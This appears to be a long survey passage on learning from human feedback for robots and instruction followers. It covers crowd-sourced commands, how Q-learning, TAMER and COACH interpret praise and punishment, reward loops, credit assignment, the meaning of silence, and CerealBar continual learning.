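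Customers could choose their own words, but the game set the tasks. *Dialogue with Robots* (2024) reports that the benchmark for the contest's simulator, Alexa Arena, has 3,000 different tasks and 46,000 human-annotated instructions and dialogues. Some commands were as simple as "turn left", much like the button presses in Pokémon. For others, people had to identify an object by its relation to something else in the room and answer questions about it. People who command a partner in a cooperative game have more freedom, because they can change their plan as they play.

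Rating a whole session also leaves a credit assignment problem, since a low score could mean that the robot misheard, picked up the wrong object, or did everything correctly in a task the customer found dull. Ratings were also optional, as in Amazon's earlier contest for chat programs, which asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how they felt about talking to the program again. *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* (2020) notes that only some users answered.

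### Describing what the robot has already done

In *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) reversed the usual order by having people supply the command after the robot had acted. They started with 3,000 recordings of a robot arm at a desk with two drawers, a cabinet and various objects. The recordings came from an earlier project in which the arm had practised tasks by trial and error, so many showed failures or nearly random movement.

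Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs, watched the recordings and summarised each as a command. Each recording received two labels, for a total of 6,000 labels and 1,699 different commands. The workers' instructions were to describe only what the robot had completed. If it tried to pick up a marker and missed, they were to write something like "Reach to the marker" or "Grasp next to the marker".

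Nair and colleagues used these labels to train a classifier, here a network that estimates whether a command has been carried out. It takes the first image of a recording, a later image and a command, and outputs a number R between 0 and 1. A higher R means a higher estimated probability that the change between the two images fulfils the command.

Suppose a recording has the label "open the left drawer". Training raises R for pairs of images from the first and last quarters of that recording. It lowers R when the images come from a recording with a different label, and when they are in reverse order, so that the drawer seems to close. The training process minimises the average of:

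loss = −log R(s₀, s, l) − log(1 − R(s₀′, s′, l′))

Here s₀ is the starting image, s is the later image and l is the command. The primes mark an example in which the images and the command don't match. For a correct match, the first term is about 0.11 if R is 0.9 and about 2.30 if R is 0.1. The classifier then works as a reward model, although no worker answered yes or no.

To carry out a command, the software uses a second network that predicts what the cameras would see after a series of actions. The software tries 48 sequences of five actions, scores the predicted images with the classifier, and generates new sequences similar to the best ones. After three rounds, the robot performs the best sequence and the process starts again from the new position.

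The robot succeeded in 66% of its trials, with ten trials for each of five commands. Its success rate ranged from 40% for opening the right drawer to 90% for opening the left. Some tests were lenient, since the left drawer started slightly open and moving the stapler any distance counted as success.

Nair and colleagues discarded almost half the recordings because workers had written that the robot did nothing or that they couldn't tell what it was doing. When the researchers kept those recordings, success fell to 26%. Small differences in the workers' wording also caused errors, though the method worked despite them. Workers wrote "open the left drawer" 140 times and "open left drawer" 101 times, and the software treated these as different commands, so it could use a recording of the left drawer opening as an example of *not* obeying "open left drawer".

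Commands collected this way are always achievable, at least in the situation where the robot was recorded, because the robot has already done what they describe. But nobody can ask for anything new, and the recordings depended on what an earlier team had trained the arm to do. The labels also don't express what people want from a robot. "Grasp next to the marker" appears 25 times, although hardly anyone would want that. The workers could probably see that the robot was trying to pick up the marker, but they were instructed to leave this out.

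Comparing only the first and last images also loses information. "Open and close the drawer" was a fairly common label, but if the drawer starts closed, the two images may look the same. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't capture commands about how to move, such as "move in a circle slowly".

### Rewording a known command

Workers can also word the same command in different ways. In *Learning Lexical Entries for Robotic Commands using Crowdsourcing*, Hu, Oh and Gershman (2016) showed Mechanical Turk workers a picture of a robot's behaviour and asked for a command in English. The workers then used drop-down lists to build a command for the same picture from a small set of terms that the robot could process, such as "navigate", "car" and "left". Finally, they reworded their original command, as if the robot had asked for help understanding it.

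The researchers collected 88 sets of commands for navigation and 120 for handling objects. They used translation software to match English phrases with the robot's terms, such as "backyard of the building" with "behind the building". The original commands yielded 160 phrase matches for navigation and 128 for handling objects, while the reworded ones yielded 748 and 298.

Workers didn't necessarily become more inventive. Hu and colleagues think that seeing the robot's terms led them to write commands closer to its language, which would make matches easier to find. Either way, the method added vocabulary but no new goals, because each picture determined what the robot was supposed to do.

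Pre-trained language models can now supply some of this vocabulary. Nair and colleagues asked nine volunteers to reword commands for a simulated arm. For example, "turn faucet left" became "Spin nozzle left". The success rate fell from 56% with the original commands to 46% with the reworded ones. When the researchers trained the same system without a pre-trained language model, the success rate fell from 40% to 21%.

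People can also write unclear commands when they know exactly what they want done. *Transforming Human-Centered AI Collaboration* (2023) reports on 8,136 crowd-written instructions for building structures in a simulated world. Annotators marked 13% of them as unclear and wrote clarifying questions. Rewording alone wouldn't reveal this problem, because someone who already knows the goal may not notice what is missing.

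*Embodied Referring Expression Comprehension in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) also collected instructions on request, but in speech and gesture. Participants described objects to a robot. Some first received guidance on the format and a suggestion to use gestures, while others described the objects however they liked. They could also choose their point of view, so one might say "The couch to my right" and another "The lamp to your left". A robot in the same room has to interpret that choice, which an online worker looking at a picture has no reason to make.

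### What makes people take part

The best evidence on incentives comes from *RoboCrowd* (Mirchandani, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), which collected demonstrations, not commands. The researchers put a two-armed robot in a university café for two weeks and let visitors control it by moving a pair of smaller arms, which the robot copied. The incentives included sweets, which some tasks delivered, and a leaderboard shown on a tablet. 231 people recorded 817 sessions.

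On the first day, visitors could pick up either of two sweets in almost the same way. They spent twice as long on the one preferred by 81% of the 16 people in a separate survey. Later, visitors could take the same sweet from an open bin or from a closed bag. They spent 4.18 times as long on the bag, and Mirchandani and colleagues take this as a sign that people enjoy a challenge. But opening a bag takes longer than reaching into a bin, so the extra time doesn't show that people chose the bag more often.

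Visitors who looked at the leaderboard gave more demonstrations, and better ones on average. This doesn't show that the leaderboard motivated them, because keen visitors may have been more likely to look at it.

People also spent 36% of their time playing freely, such as trying to make the robot unwrap a sweet. The researchers gave all free play the lowest quality score because it wasn't part of a set task. These attempts might be the most interesting part for someone collecting commands, since they show what people try when they choose their own goals.

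Greater participation didn't always produce better training data. The researchers compared policies trained only on expert demonstrations with policies that also learned from the crowd before a final round of expert training. For picking a sweet from a bin in the scene with the bag, the crowd's data raised success from 20% to 40%. For a harder task with a jelly-bean dispenser, it lowered the average score for partial progress from 48.9 to 19.7 out of 100. The researchers note that the crowd's attempts at this task were especially varied.

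It is unclear how far these results apply to commands. A visitor to the café got a sweet only if the robot's movement worked, while a person typing a command can get attention or points even if the command is useless. Aleta and Moreno suggest that players of the Pokémon game liked anarchy because the character was always responding to somebody, and that frustration may have been part of the fun. A system can therefore attract many commands without learning much about what people want.

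| Method | Who chooses the goal | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Steering one machine together | Each player, within the rules of any game | A stated goal, and a verdict on the result |
| Commands from product users | The designer sets the tasks, and users choose the words and steps | Goals outside the product, and the opinions of people who don't rate it |
| Descriptions written afterwards | Nobody in the crowd, since the recording already fixes the outcome | What people want, what the robot was attempting, and anything it has never done |
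| Rewording to order | The researcher who picks the action | New goals, and any check that the robot can carry them out |

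## What a positive or negative signal means to the learner

A system's designers have to decide what a positive or negative signal means. Suppose someone is training a virtual dog to walk along a path to a house without going into the garden. The dog takes a step and the trainer presses +1. The +1 could be a reward whose total the dog should maximize, a rating of that one step, or a sign that the step was better than what the dog usually does. These interpretations lead to different updates, so the same feedback can produce opposite behaviour.

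### Payment, rating or comparison

Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the press as a payment. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s. After each step it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α(f + γ max Q(s′, a′))

Here f is the feedback, s′ is the situation the step led to, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. α sets how far one piece of feedback moves the estimate, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Because the estimate includes later rewards, a step that received negative feedback can still have a high value if it leads to a situation where the learner can get a lot of positive feedback.

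Knox and Stone's TAMER (2008), short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, treats the press as a rating. It learns to predict the feedback itself. In the simplest case, with a separate prediction ĥ for each action in each situation, the update is:

ĥ(s, a) ← ĥ(s, a) + α(f − ĥ(s, a))

If the predicted feedback is 0.2, the trainer gives 1 and the learning rate α is 0.5, the new prediction is 0.6. The agent then takes whichever action has the highest predicted feedback and ignores what might come afterwards. This only works if the trainer has already considered where each action leads.

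MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, treat the press as a comparison with the agent's current behaviour. Their algorithm is COACH, or Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, where the "actor" is the policy and the "critic" is the person judging it. It predicts neither reward nor feedback. Each press changes the policy directly:

θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(a | s)

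θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers and π(a | s) for the probability of taking action a in situation s. The term with ∇ is the direction in which to move θ to make that action more likely. Take a dog that chooses between two actions at random, with one adjustable number for each and α at 1. One press of +1 raises the probability of the action from 50% to 73%, and another raises it to 82%. A press of −1 would lower it.

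COACH assumes that feedback behaves like a quantity called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the value the agent can expect in situation s if it keeps acting as it does now. Suppose three actions have long-run values of 1, 2 and 3. If the agent always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of 2 − 1 = +1. Once the agent always takes the best action, the middle one's advantage becomes 2 − 3 = −1, although its value is still 2. Feedback that changes with the agent's behavior in this way is policy-dependent.

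### The looping problem

Suppose the trainer scolds the dog (−0.5) whenever it steps off the path and gives it a treat (+1) whenever it steps back on. Entering the house also earns a treat, but it ends the round. On the last tile before the house, the dog can go in, or it can step into the garden and back first. Each detour adds a net 0.5, so an agent that adds up its feedback gets a higher total by delaying its entry into the house.

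Discounting later rewards doesn't necessarily help. With γ at 0.9, going in is worth 1, while an endless series of detours is worth:

(−0.5 + 0.9) / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 2.1

With these rewards, if γ is above about 0.82, the best plan is to never finish. A step limit doesn't remove this incentive. With three steps left and no discounting, one detour followed by the house gives a total reward of 1.5.

Researchers call this a positive reward cycle. A trainer can break it by making the scolding as strong as the treat, or by giving a treat only when the dog reaches the house. But if treats come only at the end, the dog learns much less about which steps were right.

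Designers can also change how the task ends. Poole and Lee report that Knox and Stone found that their agents, which summed human feedback, looped when the task stopped at the goal but not when it continued afterwards. The dog example suggests why. If every correct step earns 1 and the dog returns to the start after reaching the house, repeating the route earns 1 per step, while the detour earns only 0.25.

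TAMER avoids the loop because it considers only the feedback it predicts for its next move. On the last tile, it predicts −0.5 for the garden and 1 for the house, so it enters the house without counting the treat it could later get for coming back from the garden.

A learner gains nothing by looping when feedback follows the advantage. Suppose reaching the house is worth 1, γ is 0.9, and the dog on the last tile goes in half the time and takes the detour half the time. The tile is then worth about 0.84. Going in has an advantage of +0.16, and stepping into the garden has an advantage of −0.16. Stepping back, which this dog always does, has an advantage of 0, so the whole detour earns −0.16. In any situation, the advantages of an agent's actions average to zero when weighted by how often it takes them. A trainer who gives a treat for every return to the path, no matter how reliably the dog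 returns, isn't giving this kind of feedback.

### How people actually teach

People create such loops even when they can see that a dog might exploit them. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) showed 39 online workers a yard with nine tiles. Each worker saw 24 different dogs take one step each, covering every possible move, and responded on a scale from an uncomfortable shock (−1) through scolding, nothing and praise to treats (+1). The workers also answered questions about which mixtures of punishment and reward a dog would accept.

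Thirty-six of the 39 workers gave feedback that added up to a net reward for a dog that walked in a circle, with the longer circles scored from each worker's own answers. One six-step walk, up the path and back through the garden to the start, earned an average total of +1.20. The researchers also calculated which behaviour would maximise reward under each worker's feedback, using a discount factor (γ) of 0.99. For 38 of the 39 workers, that behaviour included a loop.

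The mixture of physical and verbal feedback could have confused people, so Ho and colleagues repeated the test with 80 others. Half used a scale of only physical treatment, from shocks to biscuits, and half used a scale of only words, from harsh scolding to strong praise. Loops appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people with the physical scale and 35 of the 40 with the verbal scale. The researchers conclude that people use reward and punishment mainly to communicate which behaviour is right. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) followed up on punishment in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* and found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates the same thing.

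However, people used feedback to communicate different things. In the original group of 39, fifteen mostly rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another sixteen rewarded any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house, and punished any step into the garden. This second style is a problem for TAMER too, because if TAMER predicts the same rating for a step forwards and a step backwards along the path, nothing in the ratings makes the dog move towards the house.

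Testing steps in isolation may also exaggerate the problem, because a trainer who sees a dog improve might stop giving treats. Ho and colleagues therefore had 37 people train a single dog for eight "days". The dog improved on a fixed schedule, whatever feedback it got. After two perfect days, it walked the six-step circle, which still earned a total of +0.67. With 41 other people and seven perfect days, the total fell to +0.19, which could be due to chance. Even then, correct steps along the path earned around 0.43.

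MacGlashan and colleagues tested more directly whether people adjust their feedback to the learner. Online workers trained a dog to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones. The researchers told each worker beforehand that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good", and showed them how each kind of dog behaved. For two rounds the dog behaved as described. In the third round every dog took the "alright" route, which avoided the green tiles but was longer than necessary. The table shows the feedback for the first step of that round, on a scale from −50 to 50.

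| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise a step if they had seen worse, and to punish the same step from the same tile if they hadn't. Fatigue can explain why trainers give less feedback over time, but not why they switch from positive to negative. However, the design made comparison easy, because the workers knew their dog's reputation and had seen the alternatives. A viewer who joins a robot stream halfway through lacks that background, and may judge a clumsy hop much more harshly than someone who has watched the robots fall over for a week.

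Neither the rating nor the comparison fits these results completely. A fixed rating would not have changed with the dog's record, and people making a pure comparison would have given nothing for steps the dog had taken correctly for seven days in a row. People seem to praise the learner less as it improves, but they don't stop altogether. The question they are asked may also matter. MacGlashan and colleagues let people give treats and punishments, while the first two Vermont streams asked viewers whether the robot was obeying, which probably invites a more absolute judgement.

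Some feedback is guidance about what an agent should do next, which Poole and Lee distinguish from feedback on what it has done. Thomaz and Breazeal reported evidence of both in a 2006 paper on reinforcement learning with human teachers. If a trainer presses +1 to encourage a dog that is facing the right way, Q-learning, TAMER and COACH will all credit the press to something the dog has already done.

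### Finding the action that earned the feedback

People take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, according to MacGlashan and colleagues, so feedback about a past action arrives late. A robot that chooses an action every 33 milliseconds will make 6 to 24 more choices in that time.

TAMER divides the press among the candidates. Its designers choose a probability distribution for the trainer's delay, p(x), and each action's share of the credit is the probability that the delay points back to it:

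c = ∫ p(x) dx, for x from (t_press − t_end) to (t_press − t_start)

If a person is equally likely to press the feedback button at any delay between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds after an action, and the robot acts every 33 milliseconds, each press could refer to about 18 actions, and each action gets about 5.5% of the credit. In one version of TAMER, the training target for an action is the sum of all nearby presses, each multiplied by that action's share of the credit.

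Whether the method works can depend on the choice of distribution. Poole and Lee describe tests of Deep TAMER, a later version that uses a deep neural network, on the Atari game Bowling. Deep TAMER did well when its designers assumed that all delays from 0.28 to 4 seconds were equally likely, and much worse with a distribution concentrated on short delays. The CerealBar study, in which users gave live feedback to an instruction follower, also used a time window to match signals to actions.

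COACH instead shifts every press back by a fixed number of steps, d, and keeps a fading record of earlier actions called an eligibility trace:

e ← λe + ∇ log π(a | s), for the action taken d steps ago

θ ← θ + α f e

λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the record fades. On their robot, MacGlashan and colleagues set d to 6 steps, or about 0.2 seconds. For ordinary presses of +1 and −1 they set λ to 0.95, so an action's share halves roughly every 0.45 seconds. For a special press of +4 they used 0.9999, and an action from two minutes earlier would still get about 70% of the credit. The trainer could therefore use one button to reward a movement and another to reward a whole sequence.

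The trace can bring the looping problem back. Suppose the trainer keeps scolding the dog for leaving the path (−0.5) and giving it a treat for returning (+1). With one update per step and no delay, the total credit for stepping off is −0.5 + λ, where λ is the share of the treat passed back to that step. Any λ above 0.5 therefore makes the dog more likely to leave the path. COACH avoids this if trainers stop praising the return once the dog does it reliably, but Ho and colleagues' results suggest that many would be slow to stop.

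Neither method would easily handle the video delay on the Vermont streams. On the first stream, the delay varied by about ten seconds, or 600 steps at the speed of the second stream's simulator. TAMER would give each step about one six-hundredth of the credit, and no single value of d would suit every viewer. Rating the whole thirty-second run, as the streams did, avoids having to estimate the timing with little basis.

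### Training a physical robot with COACH and TAMER

MacGlashan and colleagues compared the two algorithms on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. It could drive forwards or backwards, turn left or right, or do nothing. One of the researchers used a Nintendo Wii controller to train it to perform five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top.

COACH learned all five, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three that the researcher taught directly, such as following the ball, but failed at the two that combined earlier lessons. In one of these, the researcher taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then gave a +4. With COACH, the robot then drove to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER couldn't reward such a long sequence because its time window was too short. In the other, the robot was supposed to go back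 and forth between the two objects, but with TAMER it forgot part of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder.

The researchers also found a case in which praise made TAMER unlearn a behaviour. They taught the robot to stay still near the ball with many quick presses, which TAMER added into a large total. Then they taught it to drive forwards when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it with a single press, it drove off. Suppose TAMER had predicted 5 for staying and 3 for driving. A press of 1 lowers the prediction for staying, and if that prediction falls below 3, the robot starts to drive. With COACH, any positive press makes the action more likely.

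This comparison shows that COACH can run on a real robot with noisy camera data. It is weaker evidence about which algorithm suits non-experts, because the trainer co-authored COACH and deliberately used the kinds of feedback it was built for. Poole and Lee add that COACH's simple policy has trouble in more complex environments.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) developed Deep COACH, which uses a deep neural network. Agents in the video game Minecraft learned tasks from the raw image and 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback. To learn more from each feedback signal, Deep COACH stores the behaviour that led up to it and trains on it repeatedly. It also adjusts for how much more or less likely the current policy is to take each stored action than the earlier policy that took it.

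That adjustment doesn't account for changes in the trainer's standard. A trainer who pressed +1 in the third minute may have meant "better than falling into the wall", and the software may reuse that +1 in the twelfth minute, when the agent no longer goes near the wall. If people's feedback depends on the agent's current policy as much as COACH assumes, old praise becomes outdated as that policy changes.

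### When COACH is guaranteed to improve

The "convergent" in COACH's name refers to a mathematical result about the basic update, without the trace. MacGlashan and colleagues show that it leads to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the average feedback for each action is:

E[f] = Q(s, a) − v(s)

Q is the action's long-run value under the agent's current policy. v can be any quantity that depends on the situation but not on the action. Setting v to V gives the advantage. The trainer can be generous under this condition, because adding the same bonus to every action in a situation makes no difference on average. But the differences between actions have to be the right size, and a trainer who can only give +1 or −1 can't show that one mistake was ten times worse than another.

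Trainers would also need to know the agent's policy, which they can only estimate by watching. This part of the assumption looks reasonable for simple tasks. In Ho and colleagues' eight-day experiment, people's ratings of the dog's ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability. Their ratings of how much it had improved since the previous day were less accurate, with a correlation of 0.44.

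Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that the original COACH can settle on the wrong policy with other kinds of feedback, because it ignores the discount γ. In their example, going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 at once. With γ at 0.5, left is worth 9 and right is worth 10, but COACH goes left because it behaves as if γ were 1. This is probably a bigger problem for the theory than for teaching, since few people have a particular discount in mind when they train a robot.

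Shah and colleagues' corrected version, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ and doesn't let the trace fade. They prove that it converges when the feedback is the immediate reward for a step, the advantage, or 1 for every correct step and 0 for every other. "Converges" again means reaching a point where small changes don't help, which may not be the best policy. The proof assumes that the trainer uses one kind of feedback consistently and that the agent picks its actions at random according to the policy's probabilities. Arumugam and colleagues instead had their agent always take its most probable action, because people found random behaviour hard to judge.

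For feedback of 1 and 0, the proof also assumes that a perfect agent keeps receiving 1s forever. If the feedback stops at the goal, loops can again score higher than going straight there. With γ = 0.9, an agent that goes straight into the house gets 1, while one that first detours into the garden gets 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71.

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithms on a simulated 10-by-10 grid, running each ten times for 150 rounds. E-COACH and Q-learning performed well with all three kinds of feedback, so the loops didn't prevent success there. TAMER did poorly with immediate rewards, which it isn't designed for, and had some difficulty with advantages. All the feedback came from formulas, so the test can't show which kind people would give. Shah and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues' study as evidence that people rarely give immediate rewards in the sense the theory requires.

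### What silence means

Trainers often don't press anything, and the algorithms handle this silence in different ways. Q-learning treats it as a reward of 0, which lowers the estimate for an action that used to bring praise. COACH and the original TAMER make no change. COACH's rule fits trainers' tendency to stop praising behaviour that the agent has mastered. This seems to have happened with Cobot, a chat-room agent whose satisfied users gave it less and less feedback.

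But silence can be informative if the trainer uses it consistently. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, show that trainers follow different strategies. Some reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, so their silence means the action was wrong, while others punish mistakes and ignore correct actions, so their silence means it was right.

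An algorithm can handle this with Bayes' rule. Suppose a trainer praises 80% of correct actions and punishes only 10% of mistakes. The trainer then stays silent after 20% of correct actions and 90% of mistakes. If the action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, silence makes it 82% likely to be wrong:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 0.82

If a trainer has the opposite habits, the same silence means the action is 82% likely to be right. Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL) uses a model of the trainer's habits, while I-SABL tries to infer those habits during training. According to *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, interpreting silence correctly can make learning significantly faster. This requires enough feedback from one person to recognise their strategy, but the median participant on the third Vermont stream sent six signals.

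Whether people stay silent also depends on how good they think the robot is. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to watch a robot arm put coloured shapes into matching holes 64 times, and to push the arm to the right place whenever they thought it necessary. Left alone, a competent robot would have succeeded in 75% of attempts and an incompetent one in 25%. The arm either took a direct route, exaggerated its movement so that people could guess the target early (legible motion), or headed for a wrong target first. Participants believed the arm was learning from them, but it was following a script.

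People corrected the competent robot sooner than the incompetent one, although Wang and colleagues had expected them to trust it and give it more time. With legible motion, the first correction came after an average of 13.6 seconds for the competent robot and 14.8 for the incompetent one; with direct motion, it came after 13.5 and 14.3 seconds. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard, which would fit policy-dependent feedback. Their test treated all of a person's corrections as independent, so it somewhat overstates the certainty of the result. They found no clear evidence that legible motion made people better at judging when to step in.

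The paper also reports that people failed to correct 11.3% of the incompetent robot's coming failures but only 2.8% of the competent robot's. The incompetent robot was heading for failure in 48 of its 64 attempts, so people would have missed about five failures. Since only the other 16 attempts would have succeeded, failures should make up about a quarter of the attempts that people left alone, but Wang and colleagues report 4.1%. The numbers would roughly fit if the labels of the two measures had been swapped. People would then have missed 4.1% of the incompetent robot's failures and 7.1% of the competent robot's, the reverse of the published conclusion. A lack of correction would still be a less reliable sign of success for the incompetent robot, because failures would make up 11.3% of the attempts that people left alone, compared with 2.8% for the competent one.

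All these trainers were watching, but a public stream may have no viewers at times. Software can't learn anything from silence on a stream unless it also records whether anyone was there.

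## Training an instruction follower on its users' live feedback

Viewers of the Vermont streams judged very few of the runs, and the commands for those runs had often come from someone else. In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2022) instead paired each agent with one paid person, who wrote the commands, watched the agent carry them out, and pressed a button when it did something right or wrong.

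### The game and its players

The players worked with the agent in CerealBar, a game that *Executing Instructions in Situated Collaborative Interactions* (2019) had introduced for pairs of people. A leader and a follower move around a simulated landscape and collect cards, scoring a point for each set of three that differ in colour, shape and number. The leader plans what the pair should do and types instructions to the follower, who sees only a first-person view. In Suhr and Artzi's version, a neural network controlled the follower, which could move forwards or backwards, turn left or right, or stop to show that it had finished an instruction.

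The leader could give positive or negative feedback at any time and as often as they liked. They could also "reboot" a follower that was going badly wrong, which ended the attempt, deleted any waiting instructions and counted as negative feedback.

Suhr and Artzi recruited the leaders on Mechanical Turk, where 108 people passed a tutorial and a quiz. Pay rose with the score and averaged $21.85 an hour. Players chose when to give feedback, but those who gave it on more than 75% of their instructions could join an expert group with 50% higher bonuses, and 65 players earned and kept that status.

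The agent already had some skill before it interacted with users, because it had learned from 8,790 instructions in 456 games between pairs of people. This training treated every human action as correct.

### Turning key presses into rewards

The agent didn't change during a round of games. After each round, Suhr and Artzi's software turned the feedback into rewards, trained a new agent from scratch on all the data so far, and put it into the next round. It calculated the reward for action i as:

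r(i) = sign of Σ f(j), for all presses j with w(i) < t(j) − d ≤ w(i+1)

Here f(j) is +1 for a positive press and −1 for a negative one, t(j) is the time of the press, and w(i) is the time when the player sees action i begin. The constant d allows 0.2 seconds for the player to react.

Suppose three actions start at 0.0, 0.8 and 1.6 seconds, and the player gives positive feedback at 0.9 seconds. The second action is already on screen, but the software subtracts 0.2 seconds from the time of the press, which gives 0.7, so the first action gets the +1. A press at 1.1 seconds would count towards the second action. If an action receives two positive presses and one negative press, its reward is +1, because only the sign of the total matters. One positive and one negative press cancel out, and the software treats the action as if it had received no feedback.

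A fixed delay of 0.2 seconds suits fast players better than slow ones. If someone sees the first action go wrong at 0.4 seconds and takes 0.7 seconds to react, they press at 1.1 seconds, and the software assigns the feedback to the second action.

Only about 63.1% of actions got a reward in this way. To use more of the data, the software gave each remaining action the reward of the next judged action, if there was one within eight actions. If the player in the example presses the negative button only at 2.0 seconds, the third action gets −1, and so do the first two. This makes sense if the agent has turned and walked off in the wrong direction, since the player may need a few steps to see where it is going. But it penalizes a correct first action if only the later ones were wrong.

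Suhr and Artzi added some exceptions after looking at common mistakes in the feedback:

- A negative reward for stopping didn't spread to earlier actions, presumably because the agent could have walked correctly and stopped too soon.
- When the agent got a negative reward for selecting or deselecting a card, the software discarded the actions that followed.
- When a player praised an action that produced an invalid set of cards, the software discarded that action and didn't pass the praise back.

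With these rules, 82.2% of actions had a reward. A manual check of 100 instructions found that about 7% of the rewards were wrong, no more than before. But two of the exceptions depend on the rules of the card game, so another task would need its own exceptions.

### Updating the policy

For each action, training moves the policy's adjustable numbers θ in the direction:

c · r · ∇ log π(a | x, o)

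Apart from the factor c, this is COACH's basic update, with x for the instruction and o for what the agent has observed. For feedback from earlier rounds, c is:

c = min(1, probability under the policy now / probability when the agent acted)

This ratio matters most for negative feedback. Without it, training could keep lowering the probability of an action that the agent had almost stopped taking, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. If the action's probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05, c is 0.1, and the update is a tenth as strong as it would be without c. For a rewarded action whose probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.9, the ratio is 1.8, but the formula caps it at 1 to avoid overfitting to old positive feedback. Actions from the human games always have r = 1 and c = 1.

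The agent learns to maximise only the immediate reward for each action, which makes this a "contextual bandit" problem and, as with TAMER, protects the agent from looping. Spreading rewards backwards weakens this protection slightly. A step the player punished keeps its −1, but a wrong step the player ignored can be rewarded when the player praises a later correction.

### Eleven rounds of games

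The main experiment ran for eleven rounds, with 3,368 games and 46,573 instructions, and cost $15,944. After each round, expert players watched recordings of a sample of instructions and judged whether the agent had carried them out correctly. Suhr and Artzi counted every rebooted instruction as a failure:

accuracy = share judged correct × completed / (completed + rebooted)

Accuracy rose from 66.7% in the first round to 82.1% in the last, and the average score rose from 3.3 to 5.3 points per game. Players rebooted 15.2% of instructions at first and 8.7% at the end. Reboots count against accuracy, so these figures imply that accuracy on completed instructions alone rose from roughly 79% to 90%. Progress slowed after the sixth round, and Suhr and Artzi suspect that the limits of their neural network were the cause.

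Positive feedback also rose from 44.9% to 60.3% of actions, while negative feedback fell from 10.1% to 4.7%. If feedback were policy-dependent, players would be expected to praise the agent less as it improved. The increase in praise is weak evidence against policy dependence, because players had to keep giving feedback to stay in the better-paid group.

### Did the agent improve, or did its users?

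People learn how to work with an agent while it learns from them. Over the eleven rounds, the share of instructions for a single card rose from 81.5% to 88.7%, while the share for several cards fell from 6.5% to 3.7%. Instructions for several cards are harder to follow, and one wrong card can lead to further mistakes. The later agents had a somewhat easier job, so comparing the first round with the last overstates how much they learned.

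To measure this effect, Suhr and Artzi ran the first agent again alongside the last one. They assigned the agents at random, and players didn't know which they had. Over 571 games, the first agent reached 70.4% and the last 83.6%. The first agent hadn't changed, so Suhr and Artzi attribute its gain of 3.7 percentage points to the players. The 13.2-point gap between the agents is good evidence of learning, because both had the same pool of experienced players.

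The split is approximate because each accuracy figure in this comparison comes from 400 judged instructions, and the players had adapted to a series of improving agents. Some of what they had learned may have suited the last agent better than the first. But the agent also improved on a separate test using recorded games between people, which live players couldn't have influenced. Its score on a stricter measure that takes into account where the agent stops rose from 39.7 to a peak of 46.4.

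### Which parts of the training mattered

In a second experiment, Suhr and Artzi ran five versions of the agent at the same time, with 200 games per version in each round. Each player cycled through the versions in a random order.

| Version | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | Nothing | 80.3% accuracy in round 3 and 81.0% in round 4 |
| No spreading of rewards | Only directly judged actions counted | 78.1% in round 3, but it soon caught up |
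| No negative feedback | Training ignored negative presses and reboots | 76.8% in round 4 |
| Less initial data | 2,114 human instructions at the start | Rose from 34.8% to 64.2% over five rounds |
| Demonstrations only | More games between people replaced the feedback | Similar to the full method over three rounds |

Negative feedback was much rarer than positive, but an agent trained without it was about four points behind by the fourth round. The agent has only five possible actions, so learning that "turn left" was wrong narrows the choice considerably. Players teaching this agent could still press the negative button, so the experiment doesn't show how they would teach if they could only give positive feedback.

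The agent with less initial data improved fastest, which suggests that feedback can train a fairly weak agent. However, players rated only 2% of its first-round games positively. These players were paid workers and kept playing, but unpaid viewers might have left long before the agent became useful.

Probably the most encouraging result for learning from a crowd is that the full method matched the agent trained only on demonstrations while using less than half as many of them. Feedback also needs only one person per game instead of two, and it addresses mistakes that the current agent makes. Suhr and Artzi had too few demonstrations to continue the comparison past the third round, so it is unclear which approach would do better in the long run.

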